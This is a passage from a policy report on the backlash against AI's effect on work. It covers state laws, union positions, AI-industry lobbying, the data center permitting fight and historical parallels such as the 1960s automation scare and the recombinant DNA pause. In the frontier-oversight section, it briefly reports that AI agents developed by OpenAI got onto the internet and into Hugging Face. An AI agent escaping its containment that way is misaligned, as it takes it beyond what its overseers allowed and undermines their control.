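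These laws have gaps too. A manager could approve 60 automated dismissals in an hour, and a court would have to decide whether that was corroboration. SB 951 relies on employers to identify the cause of a layoff, and many will be able to cite a weak market or a reorganization as well as AI. It also requires notice only when people lose existing jobs. The drop in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers could happen entirely because employers stopped hiring, which would not trigger a notice. SB 951 does direct the state's employment department to study AI's effect on hiring, which may be its most useful provision if the study is done well.

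### Which rules still work when the AI does

How laws that reserve work for humans fare as the software improves depends on their design. A rule can last for decades without controlling much. Oregon's list of titles will probably survive because complying with it costs hospitals almost nothing, but for the same reason it won't slow them down if they decide to replace nurses.

| What the rule attaches to | Example | Effect as AI improves |
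|---|---|---|
| A title | Nursing titles in Oregon | Still informs patients, but the work can move to software with another name |
| A qualified person in charge | College instructors in California | Still applies, but that person may do less and less of the work |
| A task | Therapy in Illinois | Prevents more harm to jobs, and also more useful treatment |
| A seller's claim | The DoNotPay order | Stops restricting the product once evidence supports the claim |
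| A measured threshold | Training operations in the EU | Begins to apply, if the measure still tracks what matters |
| An employer's decision | Dismissals and layoffs in California | Applies more often |

Bans on using AI for a task face the most pressure for repeal as AI improves. As long as chatbots are poor therapists, Illinois loses little by banning them. If they become good, the ban will deny useful help to people who can't afford a therapist, and those people will have a strong argument for repeal. The bills requiring human operators in trucks would have had the same problem. The therapy ban may last anyway, because therapy was one of the occupations that Friis and Riley's respondents wanted to keep for humans however capable AI became. A ban is more likely to survive when the public objects on principle than when it only doubts the quality of AI's work.

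Laws that require proof of an AI's performance are the best of these designs for protecting customers, because they adjust to better AI without new legislation. They offer workers little, since a union that supports such a law because the software is bad has in effect agreed to accept the software once it passes the test.

Rules about employers' decisions look the most durable for workers, because they apply to a dismissal however capable the system that recommended it. They also cover more people as more employers adopt AI. However, they don't reserve any work for humans. A nurse who wants the job protected gets only 60 days' notice that it is being cut and a more honest explanation of why.

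Thresholds are promising for occupations, but the EU's threshold counts the operations used to train a model, which doesn't show whether the model can treat depression. Illinois could keep its ban but allow a chatbot to treat mild cases, with a therapist on call, once an independent trial had found that its patients recovered as well as those of licensed therapists. The state would need to name who runs the trial and who pays for it before any product was ready. The EU's experience with its missing standards suggests doing this first.

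## How parties, unions and companies turned the backlash into AI policy

Laws that reserve work for people are still unusual, and most politicians who discuss AI and work want more AI. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1,514,950 speeches by members of 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effect on work, 55.2 percent involved supporting or investing in AI, 21.8 percent regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent training, and 2.3 percent compensation for people who lose out.

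### What politicians say about AI and work

Those percentages come from 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work, about one in 285 of all the speeches in the record. To find them, the researchers searched for AI terms in many languages, which gave them 19,411 speeches, and then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, select the relevant ones. The model also recorded whether each speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and what response the speaker proposed. A speech could count in more than one category. The researchers did not tell the model which party the speaker belonged to, though some speakers presumably revealed it.

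A human coder checked the model's labels on 538 speeches and agreed 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. Agreement on what response the speech proposed was lower but still good, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A second coder checked 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty and agreed with the model on relevance 85.8 percent of the time. Errors of this size could move a party's score by a few points, but could hardly raise a score of 2.3 percent to a high one.

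Political scientists had expected compensation to be much more prominent, because earlier research on automation assumed that political debate starts after people have lost their jobs. The debate over AI started before those losses. Speeches on AI and work rose from about 0.19 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 0.57 percent in early 2026.

Much of the "regulation and restriction" category was less hostile to AI than its name suggests. Of the responses in it, 36.1 percent concerned copyright and protection for creative workers and the media, and 23.7 percent concerned rules meant to be compatible with innovation. Another 27.2 percent, only about 6 percent of all responses, concerned safeguards against job losses. The remaining 13 percent concerned human oversight and rules on managing workers by algorithm. These subcategories come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than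 the main categories.

| Party family | How speakers described AI's effect on work | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches in ten, an opportunity in fewer than one in three | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat than an opportunity | Split evenly between regulation and investment |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Investment |
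| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of speeches, a threat in about a third | Investment |

Surprisingly, radical right parties talk about AI much as conservatives do, as a matter of national strength, even though other studies have found that workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them. Social democrats, the traditional allies of unions, also lean toward investment. A union that wants restrictions therefore has few reliable allies in parliament, and it may lose some of them after an election, since governing parties were more favorable to AI than opposition parties. Chueri and Törnberg do not claim that taking office changes a party's position on AI.

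Speeches show what politicians pay attention to and how they describe it, but they are a poor guide to what becomes law. A minister can praise AI in 40 speeches while a committee adds a notice period to a labor bill without debate. The study covers only national parliaments, mainly their lower houses, so it leaves out the state legislatures that passed the laws on nursing titles and therapy, and the European Parliament, which helped write the AI Act. It ends in April 2026, before the most eventful months in American AI politics.

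### What American unions ask for

In June 2026 the AFL-CIO, whose 65 unions represent more than 15 million workers, met in Minneapolis for its first convention since 2022. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* reports that speakers attacked software that monitors workers, digital replicas, synthetics, data harvesting and discriminatory algorithms. Delegates passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech's profits and "responsible and careful technological change". They mostly asked for limits on how companies use AI, and accepted in the resolution that the technology will come.

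Some unions already have such limits in their contracts. NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can't Keep Up With AI* describes terms that require employers to give six months' notice before they introduce new AI tools. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas has also won the right to bargain again over notice, training and severance pay when an employer adds AI to a technology that its contract already covers. This lets the union negotiate protections without having to guess what future software will do.

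Other complaints at the convention were about losses that had already happened. The United Food and Commercial Workers had 12,800 members in Kroger supermarkets around Dallas in 2018 and has 8,900 now, a fall of 30 percent. The union blames software that tracks shoppers' movements, which Kroger uses to limit staff hours to the times when each part of the store is busy. Self-checkout or a loss of customers could explain part of the fall.

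Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, pointed out that unions represent only about a tenth of American workers, so contracts can't protect most workers. With Congress deadlocked, the AFL-CIO decided to concentrate on the states. California's workplace laws, which Newsom signed three months later, suggest this was a sensible choice. It also leaves the unions badly exposed, because a single federal law could pre-empt what they have won in several states.

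### Why some unions want the industry to grow

In July 2025 Weingarten's own union joined Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in setting up a $23 million academy to train teachers in AI. She says the union is not against technology but wants a better balance. The partnership may give teachers some influence over products they will have to use anyway, but it could also make the union slower to criticize the companies that help pay for the academy.

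The building trades have a simpler reason: AI gives their members work building the data centers where models are trained and run. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Sociable* that Meta and the federation of building trades unions began a training program in August 2026, as communities were turning against data centers. Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* describes an alliance of building trades and businesses that campaigns for "common-sense" regulation of these projects. For now, AI also threatens little of the trades' work, and construction workers were the group least likely to tell the Philadelphia Fed that it was affecting their jobs.

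This division became public over a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would impose a federal moratorium on new AI data centers until Congress passed safeguards on AI. Sanders had published a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Leaders at the AFL-CIO convention made clear that they did not support the moratorium. Chrissy Lynch, who heads the federation in Massachusetts, said that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them.

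Their position makes sense even for a union that is afraid of AI. If Congress stopped construction tomorrow, electricians would lose work this year, while an insurer could still replace its claims staff with software running in an existing building. The moratorium would slow the growth of AI overall and might eventually protect office workers, but nobody knows how many or when. The better argument for the moratorium is that companies badly want to build, so permission to build is one of the few things a government could trade for rules on how they use AI.

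### Executives who predict job losses

Companies have themselves done much to spread the fear of job losses. In May 2025 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. A few weeks later Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States.

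Critics of the industry have used such claims, and even its products, as evidence. Sanders's staff arrived at the figure of 100 million jobs by asking ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work AI could take over. This method is weak because a chatbot's estimate mostly reflects what people have written on the subject, including executives' statements.

Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to call it a false alarm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found job losses among young workers, which fits the direction of his forecast, but those losses are far smaller than half of all entry-level jobs.

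The forecast also benefits the people who make it. An executive who says that software will replace half of a company's junior staff is telling that company's finance director how much the software could save. The executive may also believe the forecast, and outsiders have no good way to tell sincere belief from self-interest.

### Is the industry creating a moral panic?

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, develop this suspicion into a theory. They start from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics. In a moral panic, the media exaggerate a minor incident, prominent people condemn a group as a threat to society, experts propose remedies, and the authorities impose controls that often outlast the panic. Cohen's account also holds that the anger far exceeds the harm and that the target is usually a marginal group.

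Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this pattern is reversed for AI. The people raising the alarm run the companies that make the product, and they warn about an imagined, far more powerful version of it. Luccioni and LaCroix see several benefits for the companies. Warning that a product could destroy civilization implies that it is powerful, which attracts investors. Talk of future catastrophe also draws attention away from present harms such as pollution and intrusive monitoring. And if governments respond with expensive licensing rules, large companies can afford to comply, but smaller rivals may not be able to.

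They add that the word "AI" makes all of this easier because it covers many different things. In their view, a protester who denounces "AI" as a single force repeats the companies' account of it.

The part about incentives is convincing, but the word "panic" is hard to justify. Calling a fear a panic requires knowing that it is out of proportion to the harm, and in a premature backlash the harm hasn't happened yet. Some of the evidence for discounting AI's abilities is also old. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a finding that programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, but AI's rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index suggest that such results go out of date quickly.

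Public fear also hurts the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves list San Francisco, the state of New York and Thailand among the places that have temporarily halted data center construction. They treat these halts, like strikes and copyright lawsuits, as a reaction to real strains on power, water and jobs, so it is hard to see them as products of a panic that the companies created. If fear were good for business overall, companies would have less reason to spend money fighting its results. It may still help them with investors, even if it hurts them with voters.

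Executives also disagree with one another. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and profits as much as anyone from enthusiasm about AI, publicly rejected Amodei's forecast. Anyone who argues that warnings sell AI has to explain why the largest seller of AI chips prefers reassurance. A fair test would compare what the same executives tell investors, customers and legislators, and check whether they keep issuing warnings once the warnings lead to rules that cost them money.

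### The fight over state laws

The companies have concentrated their political effort on the states. In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Unions had opposed it, as had many state attorneys general, child-safety groups and some Republican governors.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a weaker, five-year version of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, then abandoned it, saying that it could let Big Tech continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Musicians are a powerful group in Tennessee, which passed a law against AI copies of their voices in 2024. Concern for creative workers was thus one stated reason the compromise collapsed, though Blackburn also named two other groups.

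The defeated ban covered automated decision systems as well as AI models, so it could have made California's 2026 law on dismissals unenforceable.

Supporters of pre-emption kept trying. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions also opposed it.

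In August 2025, after the first defeat, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic took the other side in February 2026, giving $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI rules. NOTUS reports that AI companies' donations have given them tremendous influence in Congress, where hundreds of AI bills have stalled.

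The fund's first choice of opponent suggests that at least some of this spending was a response to people worried about dangerous AI, rather than to the backlash over jobs. It opposed Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. The bill was about catastrophic accidents and misuse, and would not have protected anyone's job. The companies might well have mobilized against such efforts even if unions had never raised the issue of automation.

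Opposition to data centers is more likely to have provoked the industry. Cawley (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* that the three companies formed the American Infrastructure Alliance, whose first task is to stop states from blocking AI data centers. Without that opposition, the group would not have needed to take on this task. But the companies also had billions of dollars in construction to protect by then, so they might have formed some kind of lobby anyway.

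### The permitting act and the anger about data centers

In the autumn of 2026 this anger turned against a national bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier, and that fights over data centers had dominated the midterm elections.

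Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced on September 30, mainly to change how federal agencies review and approve projects, especially energy projects. Much of the bill amends the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before deciding on it. Under the bill as introduced, some state and tribal reviews could replace a federal one.

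Suppose a company wants to build a data center on federal land in Nevada, with a new power line. Under the act, the agency would probably finish its review sooner. If opponents sued and showed that the review was flawed, the court could not halt the project for that reason alone while the agency corrected the mistake, according to a letter to Congress opposing the bill from the West Coast dockworkers' union (ILWU, 2026). The company would also have to pay for its own connection to the grid. Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse, one of the bill's sponsors, said it would "end data center free-loading" (ABC News, *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*, 2026).

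Opponents focused on the faster reviews. AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) called the bill a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry that would override the few means local, state and tribal authorities have to hold technology companies to account. That seems too sweeping, because the environmental policy act applies to federal decisions, and a county that refuses to rezone a farm for a data center is using a different power. Heatmap News concluded that the bill would help the industry, which some supporters denied, but was not an unqualified gift to it. It also reported that within hours of the bill's release, opponents had planned to make data centers their main line of attack.

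Two Oregon senators held up a key vote on the BAAJA permitting bill to try to keep data centers off public lands (Groetzinger, *BAAJA backers admit permitting bill will speed data center construction*, 2026). The Senate still passed the bill on November 19 by 62 votes to 33, with support from 15 Democrats (Joule Post, *Senate Passes BAAJA Permitting Bill 62-33 and Sends It to the House*, 2026). The House passed it on December 1 by 249 votes to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor and 165 against; only 11 Republicans voted no (CBS News, *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*, 2026). The president signed it two days later (The White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026).

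Unions were again on both sides of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The International Brotherhood of Boilermakers welcomed the work it would create for skilled trades (*Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, 2026), and Phillips (2026), in *Construction groups applaud passage of bipartisan permitting act*, found both employers and labor groups in construction pleased. Brad Johnson (2026), in *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA*, lists unions of dockworkers, flight attendants, nurses and teachers among the opponents. Johnson himself argues that more data centers will threaten millions of jobs.

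The dockworkers did not make that argument. Their letter is about shorter reviews, public lands, water and energy costs, and it never mentions automation, even though their employers have been trying to automate ports for decades. The flight attendants' union mentioned people's concern for their jobs, along with their communities and health. So the campaign against BAAJA was only partly a backlash against AI at work. It was also not premature, since data centers already use land and electricity.

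The opponents lost the vote, but the wider anger may have contributed to the rule that makes data centers pay for their grid connections. Towns had been fighting these projects for most of a year before senators introduced the bill, and many winning Democrats campaigned on protecting people from higher electricity bills. The rule protects households' budgets but gives no one a say in what the data centers' computers are used for.

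### Did any of this help the oversight of capable AI?

In the second half of 2026, American political debate turned to frontier AI, the most capable AI systems. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

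Amodei outlined a possible law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Luccioni and LaCroix, on the opposite political side from Sacks, suspect something similar.

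All of this followed three years of strikes, contracts and bills about jobs, but that sequence does not prove they caused it. Evidence of a causal link would be a sponsor who credits the unions, a draft that changed after they lobbied, or votes that shifted in districts where they campaigned. There is no sign of any of these for the July letter or the November proposals. The pressure came from inside the companies, and no union seems to have had a leading part in either. In a sense the signers were talking about automation of their own work, since they develop AI, but they asked for control over its pace and did not mention wages or severance.

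AI researchers may also have had a more immediate reason to worry. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had developed got onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix discuss this as a hacking incident. An event like that would worry researchers whether or not Hyundai's workers were on strike that month.

The better documented links are older, and the evidence from them is mixed. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, so at least one union that was fighting over jobs has openly supported frontier oversight. Newsom vetoed the bill. The defeat of the proposed federal ban on state AI laws had more effect. In September 2025, less than three months after the Senate rejected the ban, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety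 plans and report serious incidents. The ten-year ban would probably have left California unable to enforce that law. Unions and artists helped defeat the ban, so this is the strongest case of job-based opposition contributing to oversight of capable systems. However, they were part of a large coalition, and the vote was 99 to 1, so it is hard to argue that any single member was essential.

The Great American AI Act shows how labor's goals and frontier safety can compete. Its audits were the kind of oversight that many people worried about frontier AI wanted, but organized labor attacked the act because of its three-year freeze on state laws. NOTUS describes the freeze as covering laws on the development of AI models, whereas most of what unions have won in the states concerns how employers use AI. Labor still had reason to object, because courts might have read "development" broadly and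 the freeze could have been renewed or widened. If the freeze had stayed narrow, labor would have been turning down federal audits to defend laws that were not its own. People concerned only with frontier safety also had reason to hesitate, because the freeze could have suspended SB 53. Whether labor's opposition helped or hurt oversight depends on whether the audits would have been stronger than the state laws they replaced.

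Worried voters may also influence policy indirectly, in a way that leaves few traces, by making politicians readier to regulate AI in general. Axios found that many Democrats considering a run for president in 2028 were calling for more regulation for this reason, including governors who had once courted AI projects. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has worked on both layoffs and wider AI regulation. In November 2025 he and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed that companies report layoffs caused by AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a wider AI bill. Hawley may have moved from one concern to the other, or he may simply distrust technology companies and take up whatever complaint against them is current.

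A lasting alliance between the two groups would need demands that serve both. Tests for catastrophic risk do little for a claims adjuster, because a model that passes them all may still replace the adjuster. Amodei's waiting period is more promising, since each pause between models would also give workers more time to prepare. But it would last only 60 to 90 days, at most half the notice that Las Vegas hotel workers already get before a new tool arrives.

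## Earlier technologies that met opposition before their effects were known

The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, were fighting equipment that already competed with them, so President Lee got the timing wrong when he compared Hyundai's union to them. In Nottinghamshire they mostly smashed stocking frames, knitting machines that dated from 1589 and that the knitters used themselves. They objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, shoddy stockings and who hired people without an apprenticeship.

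### Machine breakers who acted late

England's "Captain Swing" riots of 1830 also came after the technology that farm workers opposed was already in use. Threshing, which loosens grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. A worker with a horse-driven machine could thresh about five times as much as before. The riots began in August 1830, roughly 20 years after purchases began to rise, which gives a lead time of about minus 20 years. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830.

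In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes where they found no threshing machine and 26.1 percent where they found one. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so this gap doesn't prove that the machines caused the riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil, because early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soil. Parishes with heavy clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, and soil had made no difference to unrest before 1830.

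From this they estimate that one extra machine led to more than six extra riots. The evidence that machines increased rioting is convincing, but the number is probably too high. Their count of machines relies largely on newspaper advertisements, and only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had advertisements that mentioned one, so each machine in the data probably represents several real ones.

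The unrest also had causes other than the machines. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Voth compared it to a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. Machines had about a third as much effect on rioting in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could more easily find other work.

The government sent in the army, and a special court passed 252 death sentences. The working paper *Rage Against the Machines*, an earlier version of the study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article's abstract omits this finding, so the slowdown is best treated as a possibility.

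Three later cases are closer to the present one, because people raised the alarm before anyone knew what the technology would do.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

Americans feared automation well before machines could do much. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1950 of unemployment that would make the Great Depression look like "a pleasant joke", according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. By the mid-1960s an "automation panic" had spread through the press and the public, as McGee describes in *Confronting Automation*.

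In March 1964, 35 academics, activists and technologists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum, "The Triple Revolution" (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964). It argued that computers and self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labor, so jobs could no longer be the main way of distributing income. It estimated that more than 8 million Americans wanted work and had none, twice the official figure. It asked the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income and to use its licensing power to control the speed and direction of automation.

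The committee, however, wanted the "planned expansion" of automation and rejected calls to slow technology down to give industry time to adapt. Union leaders such as Walter Reuther of the auto workers also saw automation as more beneficial than harmful. Reuther bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would make it less profitable for employers to replace people. Much of the scare was an argument about who should benefit from automation, so it was only partly a backlash in the sense used here.

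The technology was far from ready. The United States had only about 16,000 computers by the mid-1960s. Unimate, the first industrial robot, went into use in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it picked up red-hot door handles and dropped them into coolant. Workers were glad to give up that task, but few manufacturers wanted such a costly and unproven machine while labor was plentiful.

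Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on automation when the White House answered the memorandum in April 1964, so the memorandum can't have prompted his request. Congress agreed in August. The 14 commissioners included Reuther and two other union leaders, the heads of IBM and Texas Instruments, and the economist Robert Solow. The New York Review of Books said their job was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

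### "Technology eliminates jobs, not work"

In *Technology and the American Economy* (February 1966), the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress concluded that weak demand, rather than faster technological progress, had caused the high unemployment of the previous decade.

Their reasoning starts from arithmetic. If workers produce 3 percent more per hour each year, the labor force grows by 1.5 percent, and average working hours fall by 0.3 percent, output must grow by about 4.2 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. If purchases by people and governments grow more slowly than that, unemployment rises, even if machines are improving at an ordinary pace.

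Output grew by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 output grew by slightly more than 4.5 percent a year, helped by tax cuts from 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. Machines were no less capable in 1965 than in 1960, so they were unlikely to be the main cause of the earlier unemployment. Productivity was growing by 3.2 percent a year, compared with 2 percent before the Second World War, but the commissioners saw no sign of a sudden break.

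This is a good argument about total unemployment, but it is little comfort to any particular worker. The commissioners themselves said that technology helped determine who lost a job and where. Employment in coal mining, for example, had fallen by 46 percent in seven years. Several union and civil rights leaders on the commission added a note complaining that the report lacked urgency, while two executives complained that it gave technology too little credit.

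The commissioners also estimated how long a new technology takes to affect the economy. A study of 20 major innovations found that the time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years in the early 20th century to 14 years after 1945. A large economic effect took perhaps another five years. The commissioners reasoned that anything likely to matter by 1976 must already be visible in 1966. The sample is small, and software can spread much faster than a diesel locomotive, but this method is more disciplined than Simon's guess.

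### What became of the proposals

Despite their finding, the commissioners wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with 500,000 public jobs at a cost of about $2 billion. They also wanted a minimum family income, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income is below a set level. Their other proposals included 14 years of free public education and a national computer system to match people with jobs.

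But unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by the time they reported, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014). Bunk, a website on American history, says the proposals were shelved "amid economic shifts and political caution". The idea of an income floor outlasted the fear of automation. *Heineman Commission Proposal* explains that a second presidential commission proposed a universal negative income tax in November 1969. President Nixon's more limited Family Assistance Plan then failed in Congress, and *The Failure of Welfare Reform* recounts how its sponsors gave up on it before the debate ended. By then the argument was about poverty and welfare and had little to do with automation.

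Daniel Bell, a sociologist who served on the automation commission, later wrote that the revolution "quickly proved to be illusory", according to Akarinohon's *The Triple Revolution*. Pethokoukis (2026) suggests in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out* that the episode may hold a lesson for people who worry about automation today, when unemployment is again low.

The American Interest argues that automation began to take a heavy toll on American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when there was hardly any debate about it left. Politicians found it easier to blame Japan. The debate seems to have faded because public concern had shifted to Vietnam, civil rights and pollution, which fits Downs's cycle of public attention. There is little sign that people dismissed new warnings about automation because the old ones had not come true.

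### Recombinant DNA and the pause of 1974

In 1973 researchers in California joined pieces of DNA from different sources and copied them inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some biologists worried because the bacterium, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut. They feared that if it carried a gene from a tumor-causing virus and escaped from the laboratory, it might spread cancer, though nobody knew whether that was possible.

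In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance and inserting DNA from tumor viruses. The pause was meant to be temporary, and the letter called for an international meeting early the next year. Scientists almost everywhere seem to have respected the pause.

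In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. A scientist copying a gene from a harmless bacterium might need only an ordinary bench, while one working with DNA from a dangerous virus would need a sealed laboratory and a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

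The organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, and the scientists who wanted to do the experiments largely wrote their own safety rules. This did not satisfy city councilors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard was planning a laboratory for some of the riskier work. In July 1976 they imposed a three-month moratorium on such experiments, later extended it, and appointed a review board of local residents who did not work in the field.

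The board's members spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards. The council put these into a city ordinance the next month and set up a permanent committee to oversee them. Biotechnology companies began arriving in the early 1980s. People in the industry sometimes credit the clear local rules, though companies would have had good reason to settle near Harvard and MIT anyway.

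Meanwhile the evidence was becoming more reassuring. Researchers found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. Others put the DNA of a mouse tumor virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria were far less likely to cause infection than the virus itself. NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Members of Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA research in 1977, but none became law. If one had, NIH might have needed Congress's permission for each change.

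The original fear turned out to be largely mistaken, and James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted signing it. But the alarm did Berg little harm, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1980. It probably helped that he and his colleagues had asked for time to check a danger and had not predicted an epidemic. The oversight continued after the worry faded. Universities kept their biosafety committees, and the national advisory committee went on to review human gene therapy experiments until 2019.

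### Modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified crops already worked when Europeans turned against them. By 1996 American farmers were growing soybeans that survived a common weedkiller and maize that produced its own insecticide, and they were choosing these seeds over conventional ones. No one could yet show that eating the crops harmed people.

The first shipments of genetically modified soybeans reached Europe in late 1996. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Europeans had good reason to doubt official promises about food. Shoppers also had little to gain, since the crops helped farmers and seed companies but were no tastier and hardly cheaper. Opponents feared the crops would harm their health and wild plants, and many disliked the power that seed patents gave a few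 companies.

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. During those years it wrote stricter laws requiring a risk assessment, labels, and a permit that lasted at most ten years. EU farmers still grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mainly in Spain.

In 2010 the European Commission summarized more than 130 research projects and concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. Some concerns about farming did prove justified, because weeds in the United States became resistant to the weedkiller that farmers sprayed on modified fields. Neither finding led to a major revision of Europe's rules. National governments regularly split over individual crops, and since 2015 each country has been able to ban cultivation on its own territory.

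In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, often without adding anything from another species. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that plants edited this way fell under the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms, which was written before the tool existed. A breeder who made one precise change therefore needed full authorization, while one who used radiation to cause thousands of random mutations in seeds remained exempt because that method was old. This is a clear case of the misfit that critics of early rules predict, and it arose because the law regulated plants by how they were made rather than by their traits.

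Correcting it took about eight years. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2025, and Parliament adopted the new rules on June 17, 2026. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) presents them as a way to develop hardier crops that need fewer pesticides. Gene-edited plants will count as conventional if officials verify that their changes are limited and could have come from conventional breeding. Plants with more complex changes stay under the strict rules, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The regulation applies two years after it enters into force, so breeders must wait until at least the summer of 2028.

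The old dispute has influenced the new law. At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't enter the group with easier rules, however small the genetic change. Europeans were arguing about those two traits in the 1990s. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti also point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform gives breeders no route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

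ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a coalition of 30 farming and food organizations welcomed the change. Opponents say that Parliament failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders, according to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026). More safety studies would probably not win them over. Even if the plants are perfectly safe, a shopper who objects to gene editing on principle will find it harder to avoid, and a small breeder will have the same reason to fear a large company's patents.

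### How far three cases can go

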